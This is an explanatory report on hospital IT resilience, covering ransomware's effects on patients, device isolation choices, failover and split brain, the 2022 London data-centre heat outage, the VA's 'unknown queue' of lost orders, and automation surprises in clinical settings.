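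Patient volume at hospitals hit by ransomware also fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In the working paper, outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44% in the first week, more than revenue from any other outpatient service. Neprash is now leading a follow-up study of rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients, according to McDill's *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (2026).

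Patients who stay away from one hospital have to seek care elsewhere. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2023), Dameff, Tully and colleagues studied 19,857 visits to two San Diego emergency departments near a four-hospital system that ransomware hit on 1 May 2021. The visits spanned the four weeks before the attack, the four weeks of disruption and the four weeks after the disruption.

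Daily visits rose by 15%, from 218 to 251. Over four weeks, ambulance arrivals rose from 1,741 to 2,354, and the number of patients who left before a clinician saw them rose from 158 to 360. (The paper labels both figures as averages, but they make sense only as four-week totals.) The median wait for a treatment room rose from 21 minutes to 31. Confirmed strokes more than doubled, from 22 to 47, but the median time to a brain scan barely changed, from 19 minutes before the attack to 18 during it. The departments were crowded but seem to have protected their most urgent stroke patients.

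Dameff and colleagues did not measure deaths and had no comparison region, so a seasonal rise in illness could explain some of the increase. In *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024) looked at survival in the same two hospitals. Of the people whose hearts stopped before they reached hospital, 4 out of 10 survived with good brain function in the four weeks before the attack, compared with 1 out of 22 during it. Longer ambulance journeys could explain this, but the researchers lacked full data on journey times, on whether anyone saw the collapse and on whether a bystander attempted resuscitation. The difference is worth investigating, but there were too few patients to estimate the risk.

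Across many attacks, Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. Those patients already had a bed, unlike someone waiting for an ambulance, so this finding and the San Diego result can both be right. But the working paper also found no increase in deaths among patients newly admitted to neighbouring hospitals in the first week, which makes it doubtful that the San Diego result is typical.

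Short attacks may do much less harm. Dameff and colleagues cite an analysis of the WannaCry attack in Britain that found no difference in mortality, although admissions and emergency visits fell. That attack ended in under 24 hours and technical recovery was fairly quick, whereas the San Diego disruption lasted four weeks.

These studies make a strong case for stopping attacks early, but a hospital can't use 34% or 38% as its *L*. Those figures describe the effect of a whole attack, while *L* is only the extra harm from the minutes spent waiting. The studies also measure what happens when a hospital loses its systems for any attack-related reason. McGlave and colleagues date each attack from its discovery, typically the day data became encrypted or systems stopped working. A hospital that disconnected its own systems would look the same in their data as one whose systems the attackers had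 locked. If patients die because the hospital loses its health record and scanners, the same deaths are also evidence of the harm that broad isolation can do.

### Shutting everything down

On 14 May 2021, after an attack with Conti ransomware, Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) shut down all its IT systems nationwide. The HSE's board commissioned an independent review from the consultancy PwC, and the HSE published a redacted version that December as *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (HSE, 2021). PwC relied on documents the HSE provided and on interviews with selected staff.

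The first warning in this phase of the attack came on 12 May, when Beaumont Hospital in Dublin identified malicious activity and alerted the HSE, according to the Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). The attacker was still browsing folders and opening files that day and the next. *p* was lower on 12 May than on 14 May, but so was *C*, because the HSE could have isolated particular servers without interrupting anyone's radiotherapy. By 14 May there was no doubt about the attack, but the only option left had a much higher *C*. This is easy to see afterwards, but an organisation of that size presumably receives many alerts that come to nothing.

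The shutdown was quick to order, but HHS, the US health department, says in a briefing based on the review that full recovery took four months. The Stack, a technology news site, reports from the review that the attack affected more than 80% of the HSE's IT estate, which included over 70,000 devices. It also reports that 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, from surgery to radiotherapy. The HSE had almost no written plans for recovering from a large ransomware attack. Better plans would have lowered *C* directly, because a hospital that can restart its systems in days loses less by switching them off.

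These figures combine systems that the ransomware had encrypted with systems that the HSE switched off, so they do not show how much equipment the shutdown saved or whether shutting down was right. But the ransomware was already running by then, so *p* was close to 1, and the HSE had strong grounds for cutting connections before it knew which systems were clean.

The University of Mississippi Medical Center did something similar in February 2026, when it took all its systems down as a precaution and closed 35 clinics. A precautionary shutdown includes machines that may be healthy, so the chance that any particular machine is compromised can be low even when the attack is certain. The justification has to be that staff can't yet tell which machines are safe. It weakens as they find out, so a hospital in this position should bring systems back in stages, starting with those that patients need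 most. Closing clinics also reduces *C*, since many outpatients can wait a week, unlike patients in intensive care. One case can't show whether a narrower shutdown would have worked as well.

### A simulation of isolation by clinical priority

In October 2026 a group of researchers proposed a way to choose which compromised devices to isolate first. Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions*, give each device a score:

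*Q* = *r* × *d* × *f* × *k*

Here *r* is the device's clinical relevance, *d* is how much a clinical protocol depends on it, *f* is its potential to affect patients directly, and *k* is its general criticality. Each ranges from 0 to 1. With invented inputs, a heart monitor might score 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.9, or about 0.65, and a billing computer 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.001. Because the formula multiplies the factors, one low factor makes the whole score low. A laboratory interface that serves every ward but rarely affects a patient directly could score 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.1, well below the score for a single heart monitor.

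The simulated hospital has 100 devices in five groups, with more links within groups than between them. In each of 100 trials, some devices start out compromised and the attack then spreads along the links for three rounds. Staff can isolate at most *B* devices in a round (the capacity) and act in round *τ* (the delay). The main experiment uses a capacity of 5 and a delay of 1, and further runs use capacities of 2, 5 and 10 and delays of 0, 1 and 2. With mid-range vulnerability and no other defences, the published formula gives about 23 compromised devices at the start, so a capacity of 5 covers fewer than a quarter of them.

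With a capacity of 10, waiting until round 2 instead of acting at once raised the clinical-impact score by 24%, from 3.412 to 4.231. Clinical impact is the sum of *Q* over all the devices that stop doing their clinical job. Cyber exposure, which measures how many important devices the attacker controls, rose by 26%, from 19.699 to 24.868. Neither measure counts patients, and a round does not correspond to any number of minutes.

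The delay result follows almost entirely from the simulation's set-up. The simulated staff isolate only compromised devices, so *p* is effectively 1, and isolation does no harm, so *C* is 0. With those values the decision rule always favours immediate isolation, so the simulation can't help a hospital decide whether to wait. Patel and colleagues say that they do not model the consequences of disconnecting a device during care, and that the results do not show immediate isolation to be clinically safe.

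The order of isolation is the paper's more original idea, but its results do not show whether the order helps. The researchers describe comparing isolation by score with isolation by identification number, but they report response figures only for isolation by score. There is some reason to doubt that isolating by score would work much better. In the published equations, an attack spreads more easily from a device that has high privileges and is trusted by other systems, and *Q* includes neither property. Unless the clinically important devices also happen to be the best connected, isolating them first would stop little extra spread.

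Worse, the score ranks the heart monitor first for disconnection and the billing computer last. That order is wrong if isolation itself does harm. A hospital could more safely use the same scores to decide where to send nurses first.

The researchers acknowledge that all the model's parameters are assumptions. Nobody has tested the method against records from a real hospital. Five of the six authors work for MediTechSafe, a vendor, and the sixth works for TeamLogic IT, an IT support company, so both companies could benefit if hospitals adopted this kind of approach.

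### Between isolating and waiting

Hospitals can make part of this decision before an attack by ranking their devices. The ranking records *C* for each kind of machine, which clinicians can estimate far better in advance than an analyst can during an attack. The security team then isolates office computers and most printers immediately, but phones the ward before isolating monitors and pumps. Patel and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that plans should separate connections a hospital can block immediately from those that need clinical coordination.

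A ranking by type of machine is crude, because *C* depends on the patient. A monitor in an empty room is no more urgent than a billing computer, so the list needs a way to check whether a device is in use, even if only by phone. It also has to include systems that nobody on the ward would think of. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, written by medical physicists, describes attacks on a radiotherapy company's cloud storage that affected more than 40 health systems. One of them, Yale New Haven Health, had to leave over 200 cancer patients untreated for more than a week. A list of treatment-room equipment would have omitted the company's storage system, which was hundreds of miles away.

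Partial blocking keeps the connection the patient needs and cuts the rest, much as Microsoft's isolation exclusions do for a computer. The hospital could let the side-room monitor send readings to the central station and block all its other connections. *C* then falls almost to zero because the nurse still sees the heart rhythm, but an attacker could still use the open connection. The hospital must set up the block in advance, since working out which connections a monitor uses takes longer than isolating it.

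One-way connections narrow the route further. In Patel and colleagues' model, the clinical-impact score rose from 4.4 to 6.3 when data could flow in both directions instead of one. That score is no better grounded than the model's other numbers, but the mechanism makes sense, because an attacker elsewhere on the network can't send commands to a pump that only transmits. If the pump itself is the suspect device, however, a one-way link out of it protects the pump but leaves the receiving system exposed.

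A hospital can apply the same idea to a partner organisation. In 2020 ransomware hit one hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's imaging referral network. According to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, that hospital was disconnected from the network, and radiology had to switch to paper. The disruption was significant, but far smaller than disconnecting every hospital in the group would have caused.

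Time-limited isolation cuts a machine off at once and reconnects it after a set period unless someone extends the block. It suits a machine whose user can manage briefly without it, and it limits the damage from a false alarm that nobody reviews. The right period is hard to choose. In the side-room case, a timer short enough for the patient would run out before anyone had reached the on-call analyst. The monitor would reconnect with the alert still unreviewed, and a real attack could then spread again. A longer timer protects the network but leaves the patient unmonitored. The method works best when the alert goes to the ward as well as to the analyst, so that a nurse is at the bedside while the machine is disconnected.

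In a "code dark", the hospital announces an attack as it would a fire, and staff unplug devices from the network by hand. Software can isolate a machine in seconds, but a person standing next to the patient can see that a pump is in the middle of an infusion and leave it until last, which no security console can do. Code dark also works when attackers have disabled the console, and on devices too old to run security software. The first step in the sample response plan that Gao and colleagues print is to disconnect the infected server's network cable.

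Code dark is slower, though, and it depends on training. A wireless monitor has no network cable to pull, so staff need to know how to turn off its connection, and a nurse in a hurry could unplug the power instead. Clear cable labels would help. Reconnecting takes even longer, because someone has to revisit each device after the security team declares it clean. The announcement also reaches every ward at once, so a false alarm disrupts the whole hospital. Under the decision rule, a hospital should reserve code dark for confirmed attacks and handle single alerts with the ranking and a phone call.

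## What goes wrong when backup systems take over, or fail to, by themselves?

When an attack or a broken part stops a hospital system, a standby can take over only if the same problem hasn't stopped it too. In July 2022, heat disabled two London data centres that were supposed to cover for each other, and the hospitals that relied on them worked on paper for days, and in some areas for weeks. A standby that takes over can also cause harm if it lacks the latest records or if the main system is still running.

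### How a failover works

Failover starts with health checks. Every few seconds, the main system sends a short signal, called a heartbeat, to the standby or a separate monitoring program. A server can keep sending heartbeats while its database is frozen, so a better check also tries a real task, such as opening a test patient's record.

The software then has to determine whether the main system has failed. A missing heartbeat could also mean that the cable between the two systems is broken, so the software waits for several missed heartbeats in a row. With a heartbeat every five seconds and a limit of six misses, it acts after 30 seconds. A lower limit shortens real outages but causes more false alarms.

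The next step is to promote the standby, which until now has accepted only copies of the main system's data. Once promoted, it finishes loading the copies that have arrived and starts accepting new entries from staff.

Users' computers then have to find the standby. The failover software usually gives the standby the main system's network address, or updates the directory where computers look the address up. Some computers keep the old address for several minutes, so one ward may be working again while another still sees an error. The interfaces to the laboratory and pharmacy also have to reconnect, and an order in transit may be lost or arrive twice.

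Failback, the return to the repaired system after a failover, needs more care than releasing an isolated computer, which an analyst can often do with one command. The standby now holds records that the repaired system lacks, so staff copy those records back, check them, briefly stop new entries and then move the users. This work is planned in advance and can take all night. If somebody reconnects the wards to the old system without doing it, staff can no longer see anything entered since the failover.

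### How much data and time a hospital can lose

Engineers set two targets for a failover. The recovery point objective is the longest stretch of recent records the hospital accepts losing, and the recovery time objective is the longest it accepts being without the system.

In an invented example, a hospital copies its medication records to a standby system every 15 minutes, most recently at 02:00. At 02:04 a nurse gives a patient morphine and records the dose. At 02:09 a doctor stops another patient's blood thinner because of bleeding. The main system fails at 02:14, and the standby takes over at 02:16 with the records from 02:00.

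After a two-minute outage that few people would notice, the record shows the morphine as due and the blood thinner as active, so another nurse could give both. If staff record 100 doses an hour at night, about 23 doses are missing from the record. In a morning drug round with 600 doses an hour, 140 would be missing.

Staff can't tell from the screen that recent entries are missing unless the standby displays the time of its last copy. If they know that time, they can look in other systems for records from the missing minutes. The drug cabinet's log, for example, may show that someone removed morphine at 02:03, but not whether the patient received it.

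If a backup copy starts every *T* minutes and takes *c* minutes to arrive, a hospital can lose up to *T* + *c* minutes of data in a failure. A hospital that can tolerate losing 15 minutes of data therefore has to start a copy at least every 13 minutes if each takes two minutes to arrive.

Synchronous copying reduces the loss to almost nothing. The main system waits for the standby to confirm each entry before showing the nurse that it is saved. The wait grows with the distance between the two systems, and if the link fails, the main system must either stop accepting entries or continue without a current copy. Synchronous copying also copies mistakes. If faulty software deletes a patient's allergy list, the list disappears from both systems within moments, so the hospital still needs older backups.

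### When two copies are in charge

If the link between two data centres fails while both are healthy, the standby stops receiving heartbeat signals and takes over, but the main system keeps running. Engineers call this "split brain". Each copy accepts entries from the wards that can reach it, so a doctor could stop a drug on one copy while a nurse connected to the other continues to give it. When the link returns, someone has to merge two versions of the same patient's record, and software can't always determine which of two conflicting orders should stand.

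The usual protection is a third computer, called a witness, at a separate site. The main system, the standby and the witness have one vote each, and a system needs two votes to accept entries. The witness votes for only one system at a time, so the main system and the standby can't both be in charge. But a main system cut off from the other two has to stop accepting entries, even if it is working properly and nearby wards can still reach it.

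Failover software can also cut the old system's power, or its access to storage, before promoting the standby. This is called fencing. If the fencing command gets no reply, the software must either promote the standby anyway, and risk split brain, or leave the hospital with no working system.

Some hospitals keep the final switch manual to avoid this. Software prepares the standby system and raises the alarm, but a person orders the switch. Before deciding, that person can phone the other data centre, ask how long a repair will take, and check how old the standby's data is.

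### A heatwave at two data centres

Guy's and St Thomas', a group of public hospitals in London, ran 371 IT systems from two data centres less than two miles apart. Each centre was supposed to take over if the other failed. One product, Zerto, copied servers between the sites almost continuously, and another made a backup every night.

In its review, Guy's and St Thomas' (2023) reports that a cooling unit at the Guy's data centre shut down at 12:18 on 19 July 2022, a day when the temperature in London passed 40°C. A trip switch automatically stops such a unit when the pressure inside gets too high. This protected the cooling equipment but left the computers to overheat. A cluster of 17 more trips followed over 40 minutes. By 14:16 the room had reached 50.3°C, about 30 degrees above normal.

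Staff began shutting down equipment at Guy's and planned to move its services to St Thomas'. But at 14:22 storage disks at St Thomas' started to fail as well. The room holding them had peaked at 36.2°C, below the equipment's 40°C limit, and the review concludes that heat, dry air and the equipment's age probably combined to cause the failure. The disks worked in groups of 20 to 22, and each group could survive the loss of only two. More disks failed while staff tried to rebuild the groups.

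Automatically switching to St Thomas' would probably not have prevented the outage. If every service had moved there when the first cooling unit tripped, the services would have run for about two hours before the disks failed. Spraying the outdoor cooling equipment with cold water was more useful. The trust had planned to do this at St Thomas', but a broken hose connector delayed it. Nobody had prepared for it at Guy's, and staff there had trouble finding a water supply.

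The Guy's data centre was running again by 09:15 the next morning, but electronic prescribing took ten days to return, and the trust needed until the end of August to restore most clinical functions. The double failure had left some of Zerto's backup servers in a "conflicted state", so staff had to extract and copy files by hand. This may not have been split brain, because the review doesn't describe two copies both accepting entries. The planned order for restoring systems was on one of the damaged disks, and it was partly wrong because nobody had recorded some of the dependencies between systems. Replacement storage took about four weeks to arrive.

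The trust also risked losing up to 24 hours of changes on eleven servers, five of which held clinical applications and data. For those, staff had to rely on the previous night's backup and on whatever a specialist company could recover from the damaged disks.

In the weeks ending 24 and 31 July, diagnostic tests fell to 68% of their usual July level and planned surgical admissions to 71%. By the end of September, staff had filed 166 incident reports linked to the outage. Reviewers classed one as moderate harm, 20 as low harm and 145 as no harm. In the moderate case, a pancreas transplant could not go ahead because blood results were too slow for staff to monitor the patient safely after surgery. The pancreas went unused, but the patient later had a successful transplant. A medical examiner flagged two deaths for investigation, but reviewers found no connection to the outage.

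These figures are reassuring but provisional. The harm review was still open when the trust published them, staff reported fewer incidents while the systems were down, and harm from failing to order a test in July could take months to appear. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, also found no recorded harm from a three-week failure of the pathology system at another English hospital. They spoke to only 16 staff, two to five months afterwards, so their study could identify risks but not count injuries.

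### An abandoned project that blocked a restart

Work on a backup arrangement can prolong an outage. *Fundamental On Situational Surprise* (Wears and Webb, 2011) describes a large teaching hospital that lost almost all its computer systems for 67 hours, starting shortly before midnight on a Monday.

The problem began when a piece of network hardware broke. Staff replaced it, but the system would not restart because of software or hardware modules left over from an abandoned project, which nobody in IT knew were still there. The project had aimed for "high availability computing", a general name for designs that keep a service running when parts of it fail. A second piece of hardware had also failed independently, and staff replaced that too. The system still would not start, because the project had changed the permissions on the system's start-up files and nobody in IT could correct them.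 It took about 36 hours to understand all this.

Tuesday's planned operations were well under way before managers realised how serious the outage was. They then cancelled all elective procedures on Wednesday and Thursday, including 52 major ones, and diverted at least 70 ambulance patients to other hospitals. Laboratory tests and scans ran four to six hours late. The direct cost was close to $4 million. Wears and Webb knew of no injuries or loss of stored data.

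The emergency department also had trouble with an untested backup, a quick way of registering patients that it was about to introduce and started using early. Departments turned out to be using the same data field for different things, and several patients got "lost" in the system. Staff switched to the numbers and armbands that the hospital kept for mass-casualty events.

A planned restart would probably have exposed the leftover modules at a time the hospital chose. A failed test becomes a real outage, which is a serious risk, but unlike a part failure, a test can be scheduled for a quiet night with extra staff and the vendor's engineers present. The Guy's and St Thomas' review recommends regular recovery drills, possibly including full outages.

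Wears, Wreathall and colleagues took a similar view in their project on health IT in emergency departments, *Reducing Risks by Engineering Resilience into HIT for EDs*. They considered failures inevitable and focused on recovering from them quickly, drawing on guidance from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Managers and IT staff generally liked the resulting guidance but doubted that their organisations would commit the time to follow it.

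### Sutter Health and Mass General Brigham

Two other large outages are easy to mistake for failed failovers. At Sutter Health, a hospital group in northern California, systems went down at about 10:30 p.m. on 14 May 2018. According to The Press Democrat, the outage affected all 24 hospitals, and the network came back at 2 a.m. on 16 May, more than 27 hours later. Becker's Hospital Review, citing a Sacramento newspaper, reported that the outage ended at about 9 a.m.

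Sutter blamed the network outage on a fire suppression system that activated in one of its data centres, and a spokesperson said there had been no fire. Such systems often work automatically, but officials could not say how this one had come on, according to NBC Bay Area's *Sutter Health Hospitals Back Online After Network Outage*. A sensor fault or a person's mistake could have set it off.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Sutter Health's computer network outage forces surgery cancellations* reported that clinicians at one Oakland hospital could not log on to the health record and that some procedures had to be postponed. Sutter's chief executive said that everyone had received safe care, but KFF Health News' *Concerns Rise As California Hospitals Provide Few Details* (2018) reported that patients, doctors and nurses described something different.

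Losing one data centre should not stop 24 hospitals if another can take over. Sutter did not say in its public explanation whether it had a standby. The standby may have failed, Sutter may have had none for some systems, or staff may have decided against using it.

Even less information is available about an outage at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group based in Boston. The television station WHDH (2026) reported that computers went down at more than 12 of its hospitals around noon on a Thursday in 2026 and began to return that night. According to Boston 25 News (2026), the group activated its incident command team and moved to paper. The group said that the outage was not a cyberattack and that care had continued except for some elective outpatient procedures. One patient recovering from surgery could not move to a rehabilitation centre because staff could not complete the electronic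 documents.

Mass General Brigham had not identified the cause that night, so there is no basis for calling this a failover failure. An employee told WHDH that the problem was the Wi-Fi connection. If so, a standby server might not have helped, because ward computers could not have reached it.

### Automatic or manual?

None of these outages shows whether an automatic trigger works better than a manual one, so the choice has to be based on how failover works. An automatic trigger saves the time it takes to reach someone, which matters most at night, but it may switch to the backup when waiting a few minutes would have been safer.

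The table uses invented numbers for a standby that can be up to 15 minutes behind. The software switches in two minutes, while a person needs 40 minutes to answer the call, investigate and decide.

| Fault | Automatic switch | Manual switch |
|---|---|---|
| Network fault that clears in 3 minutes | 2-minute outage, up to 15 minutes of records missing | 3-minute outage, no records missing |
| Main system is dead | 2-minute outage, up to 15 minutes of records missing | 40-minute outage, up to 15 minutes of records missing |

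If a hospital has eight brief network faults and two real failures in a year, its systems are down for 20 minutes with automatic switching and 104 minutes with manual switching. But automatic switching can leave up to 150 minutes of records missing, compared with up to 30 for manual switching. After a false alarm, staff can usually recover the missing records, but they have to find them in the old system and merge them.

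Whether gaining 84 minutes of service justifies losing two hours of records depends on the function. A central monitoring station should probably switch automatically, because a nurse needs to see the current heart rhythm far more than a trace from ten minutes ago. For medication records, missing entries can lead to a double dose, so a manual switch is safer unless the standby is fully up to date. If data is copied synchronously between two servers in the same building, the case for automatic switching is strong for both monitoring and medication records.

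A manual trigger also needs a deadline, because engineers who expect to fix a fault in ten minutes may, two hours later, still think they are about to fix it. ONC advises that the policy should trigger a warm site before an outage has lasted two hours, which takes the decision away from the people absorbed in the repair.

### Software that repairs itself

In *Self-Healing by design*, Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen (2026) propose that software for ships and air traffic control should repair itself before a failover becomes necessary. Software from TNO, the Dutch research organisation where they work, regularly stops a program and restarts it from a clean copy, even if nobody has found a fault. This removes malware or errors that exist only in the running program.

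Restarting a program automatically is fairly safe if the program stores no data of its own and has duplicates running. It is harder when someone is using the program to steer a vehicle. In TNO's demonstration, the user has a main display, which combines many sources of data, and a simpler alternate. The proposed software counts down before restarting the main display so that the user can switch to the alternate first. The user can press a button to switch immediately or to postpone the restart, though not indefinitely. If the user has already switched to the alternate, the software treats that as a sign of trouble and leaves the alternate running.

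Finner and colleagues also describe three levels of autonomy. At the low level, the software does little more than keep a log. At the medium level, it makes limited changes by itself but needs a person's approval for several others. At the high level, it makes high-stakes decisions and can change its own rules. They suggest that organisations start low and allow more autonomy as the software gets better at judging the situation. They want people to be able to suppress a repair, for example to keep an important radar running even though an attacker has probably compromised it.

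A hospital could use the same idea for a monitor during an operation. The countdown is harder to apply to a health record system, which may have thousands of users, while TNO's demonstration has one. If any user can postpone a restart, someone nearly always will, but if only the IT department can, the surgeon loses the override. Restarting one ward's displays at a time, and letting the nurse in charge postpone the restart, might be a reasonable compromise, but the paper reports no trials with users.

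Restarting a program also cannot recover lost data, such as the morphine entry in the earlier example, or repair broken hardware, such as the disks at St Thomas'.

### What a read-only copy can replace

A read-only copy lets staff look up records but not add to or change them, so it can't cause split brain. Staff can therefore open it immediately, without first finding out whether the main system has failed.

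Two events at Sutter in August 2013 show how much it helps when staff can still read existing records during an outage. During an eight-hour planned upgrade, nurses could read medication orders and patient histories, and they wrote new information on paper, according to Healthcare IT News' *Setback for Sutter after $1B EHR crashes*. Days later the EHR failed without warning, and staff could not see what drugs their patients were taking. The nurses' union provided both accounts.

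The copy gets older as the outage goes on. With the hourly refresh that ONC recommends, it is at most about an hour out of date when the main system fails. By the end of an outage like Sutter's in 2018, it would be more than a day old. A patient's allergies will probably not have changed by then, but blood results and drug doses may have.

A read-only copy also can't send an order to the laboratory, record a dose or receive a new result. Much of the disruption in these outages came from losing these functions. The transplant team in London needed new blood results. Doctors at the hospital that Wears and Webb studied hesitated to discharge patients whose results had not arrived, which kept beds full. In Boston, staff had to complete a document before the patient could move. Even a complete copy of the old record would have solved none of these problems, so hospitals also need downtime procedures.

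The copy must also survive whatever stopped the main system. At Guy's, a copy stored in the same data centre could have overheated with everything else, and a copy that staff can reach only over the hospital network would be useless if that network failed. It is safer to keep a copy on a computer in each ward, connected directly to a printer, with both on emergency power.

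## Why does automation surprise the people who must correct it?

An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its users did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. This usually happens because the system changes something without showing it, or works well for so long that people stop checking it and get out of practice at the job themselves. Either way, the override comes late because people can't correct an action they haven't noticed. At a US veterans' hospital, clinicians signed thousands of orders that never reached the departments they had chosen. In a heart intensive care unit, staff took about five hours to discover that the central monitoring system had stopped recording.

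### From control rooms to operating theatres

The idea that automation can make the remaining human work harder began in industry. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist, wrote *Ironies of Automation* mainly about process plants, where computers had taken over processes that operators once controlled by hand. Designers automated what they could and left operators with the rest, which was mostly watching the computer and taking over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that operators need more skill than usual at that point, because something has already gone wrong, yet they have had less practice than the operators before them.

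Pilots met the same problem when airlines introduced flight computers. They asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) collected pilots' experiences with the flight management system, a computer that helps to plan and fly the route. They also ran an experiment on how well pilots kept track of it. In 1997 Sarter, Woods and Billings used the term "automation surprises" for cases where the system did something the crew did not expect, or failed to act when they expected it to. These surprises begin when the crew is wrong about what the automation is set up to do.

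Woods also studied the same question in surgery with Cook, a doctor. For *Adapting to new technology in the operating room* (Cook and Woods, 1996), they observed 22 heart and chest operations after a hospital introduced a computerised monitoring system for anaesthetists. The system created extra mental and physical work, which tended to come when the anaesthetists were busiest. Cook and Woods call this "clumsy automation". The anaesthetists coped by changing how they set up the system and how they worked.

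Twenty-two operations with one product can't show how common the problem is, but its timing matters for overrides. A system that saves ten minutes in a quiet hour and adds two in a crisis looks good on average, but the patient may have needed those two minutes.

### Orders that went nowhere

On 24 October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital in Spokane, Washington, became the first VA hospital to use a new electronic health record from Cerner, which Oracle later bought. The VA's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), investigated one feature of the record in *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022).

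A doctor who ordered a scan or a follow-up appointment had to choose a location from a drop-down list. The software could deliver the order only if that location was matched to that type of order, but the list also included unmatched locations. If the doctor chose one of those, the software accepted the signature, showed the order as successfully placed and moved it to the "unknown queue", a list for undeliverable orders. Clinicians did not know the queue existed, and the software did not alert them when an order went there.

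Four days after the launch, a radiology technician filed a help-desk ticket because patients were asking about scans that nobody had scheduled. The next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders from the changeover, when staff had re-entered old radiology orders by hand. By June 2021 the total had passed 11,000, 77% of them for radiology.

A Cerner employee sent the hospital a daily list of stuck orders, and staff had to cancel each one and enter it again with a location that matched. Cerner removed the unmatched locations from the drop-down list in September 2021, almost 11 months after the first ticket, and added a warning for the person ordering in February 2022. The hospital could not produce its own list of stuck orders until March 2022. On 23 June 2022 the head of the records programme said that the queue now held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found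 522 that morning.

VA clinicians carried out 1,286 assessments and identified 149 cases of harm. They classed 95 as minor, 52 as moderate and two as major. In one of the major cases, a doctor had ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, but the order went to the queue and nobody booked the appointment. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand and a plan to kill himself, and went into a psychiatric hospital. In a case classed as minor, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months before anyone scheduled the care his doctor had ordered. The inspectors did not independently verify these figures, which came from the department.

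VA's deputy secretary disputed much of this, saying that unfulfilled orders were mainly due to human error, such as data-entry mistakes, and that the radiology orders should not have counted because they had been filled. He was right that somebody had picked the wrong location each time. But the old system rejected invalid orders and alerted the doctor immediately, so the mistake took seconds to fix. In the new system, the same mistake could mean that a patient missed an appointment. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output over contrary evidence, does not fairly describe what happened either. The doctors had no contrary evidence, because the screen showed that the order had gone through.

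Customers had been discussing the queue on Cerner's help forum since at least 2014. In documents it supplied, Cerner claimed that a VA leader had approved the queue's use in January 2020, but that leader denied knowing about it, and VA officials could not produce the email that supposedly recorded the approval. VA OIG had recommended that the department review why Cerner failed to tell it about the queue, and closed that recommendation as not implemented in September 2022. It closed its other recommendation, to evaluate the queue and the fixes, as implemented in February 2023.

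Hospital leaders in the region strongly opposed removing the queue. Their opposition was reasonable, because without a queue an undeliverable order might leave no trace. The queue caught these orders, but the hospital had no way to find out when it had caught one.

### Which mode is it in?

A mode is a setting that changes what a system does with the same input. An autopilot might hold an altitude in one mode and a rate of descent in another, so a pilot who turns the right dial in the wrong mode gets an unwanted result. Mode confusion is more likely when the automation can change modes by itself, because the user may not know that the mode has changed since they last set it.

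The University of York's hypothetical insulin pump, which can change a patient's dosing scale by itself, could cause this kind of confusion. A nurse who starts her shift an hour after the change and overlooks the marker on the display might take the new dose for a mistake and change it back, overriding a correct action. A failover can have a similar effect if staff don't realise they are now using the standby.

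Simplifying the controls doesn't necessarily help. *"Human Factors" Improve Safety* (Weltner, 1991), an anaesthetist's conference report, describes a critique of a new heated humidifier that looked misleadingly simple and gave users a wrong idea of how it worked. The critic thought that following the published design guidelines would not have prevented the flaws.

### Watching a system that works

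Supervising a system is difficult. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A nurse monitoring twelve patients at a central station has plenty of heart rates and alarms to look at. But the station itself hardly ever fails, so she can't keep watching for a failure.

People who only supervise also know less about the current situation. In the plants Bainbridge described, manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no time to prepare this way and must act on whatever the screen shows.

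Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Imagine a ventilator that automatically adjusts the oxygen supply to keep a patient's blood oxygen at 94%. As the patient's lungs get worse over several hours, the ventilator raises the oxygen from 30% to 100%, and the reading on the monitor stays at 94%. Once the ventilator has no more oxygen to add, the reading falls quickly. A nurse adjusting the oxygen by hand would have noticed hours earlier that the patient needed more and more of it. Bainbridge proposed that the automation also monitor for unusual changes in what it is controlling, so this ventilator would raise an alarm at, say, 60% oxygen.

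The clinical evidence on this is thin. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, published between January 2015 and October 2025. Few discussed loss of awareness or loss of skill, and the reviewers found no systematic prospective evaluation of either. They cite one qualitative study in intensive care, which suggested that more automation may leave clinicians less able to detect and respond to a system's errors.

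### A heart unit without its recordings

Jabin, in *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data*, a case report published in April 2026, took a single incident from a national reporting database. The central monitoring system in a heart intensive care unit lost contact with its server twice in one day, at around 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. During those periods the system neither displayed live readings nor stored them. Staff discovered this at 4 p.m., when they tried to look back at the recordings. (The article gives the date as 18 January 2026 but also says that dates were removed from the report before the analysis, so it may not be the real one.)

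A colleague with extra training on the system tried to restart it, following instructions the unit had received earlier. The restart command did nothing, and then the screen froze. The IT department had to restart the main computer.

Although this was a breakdown rather than an autonomous action, it was an automation surprise because staff assumed the system was recording and no alert had told them otherwise. The incident narrative does not explain why nobody missed the live readings sooner. Perhaps the gaps were short, or the nurses were relying on the bedside monitors. In terms of the time budget, noticing the problem took about five hours from the first gap, so a faster restart would have made little difference.

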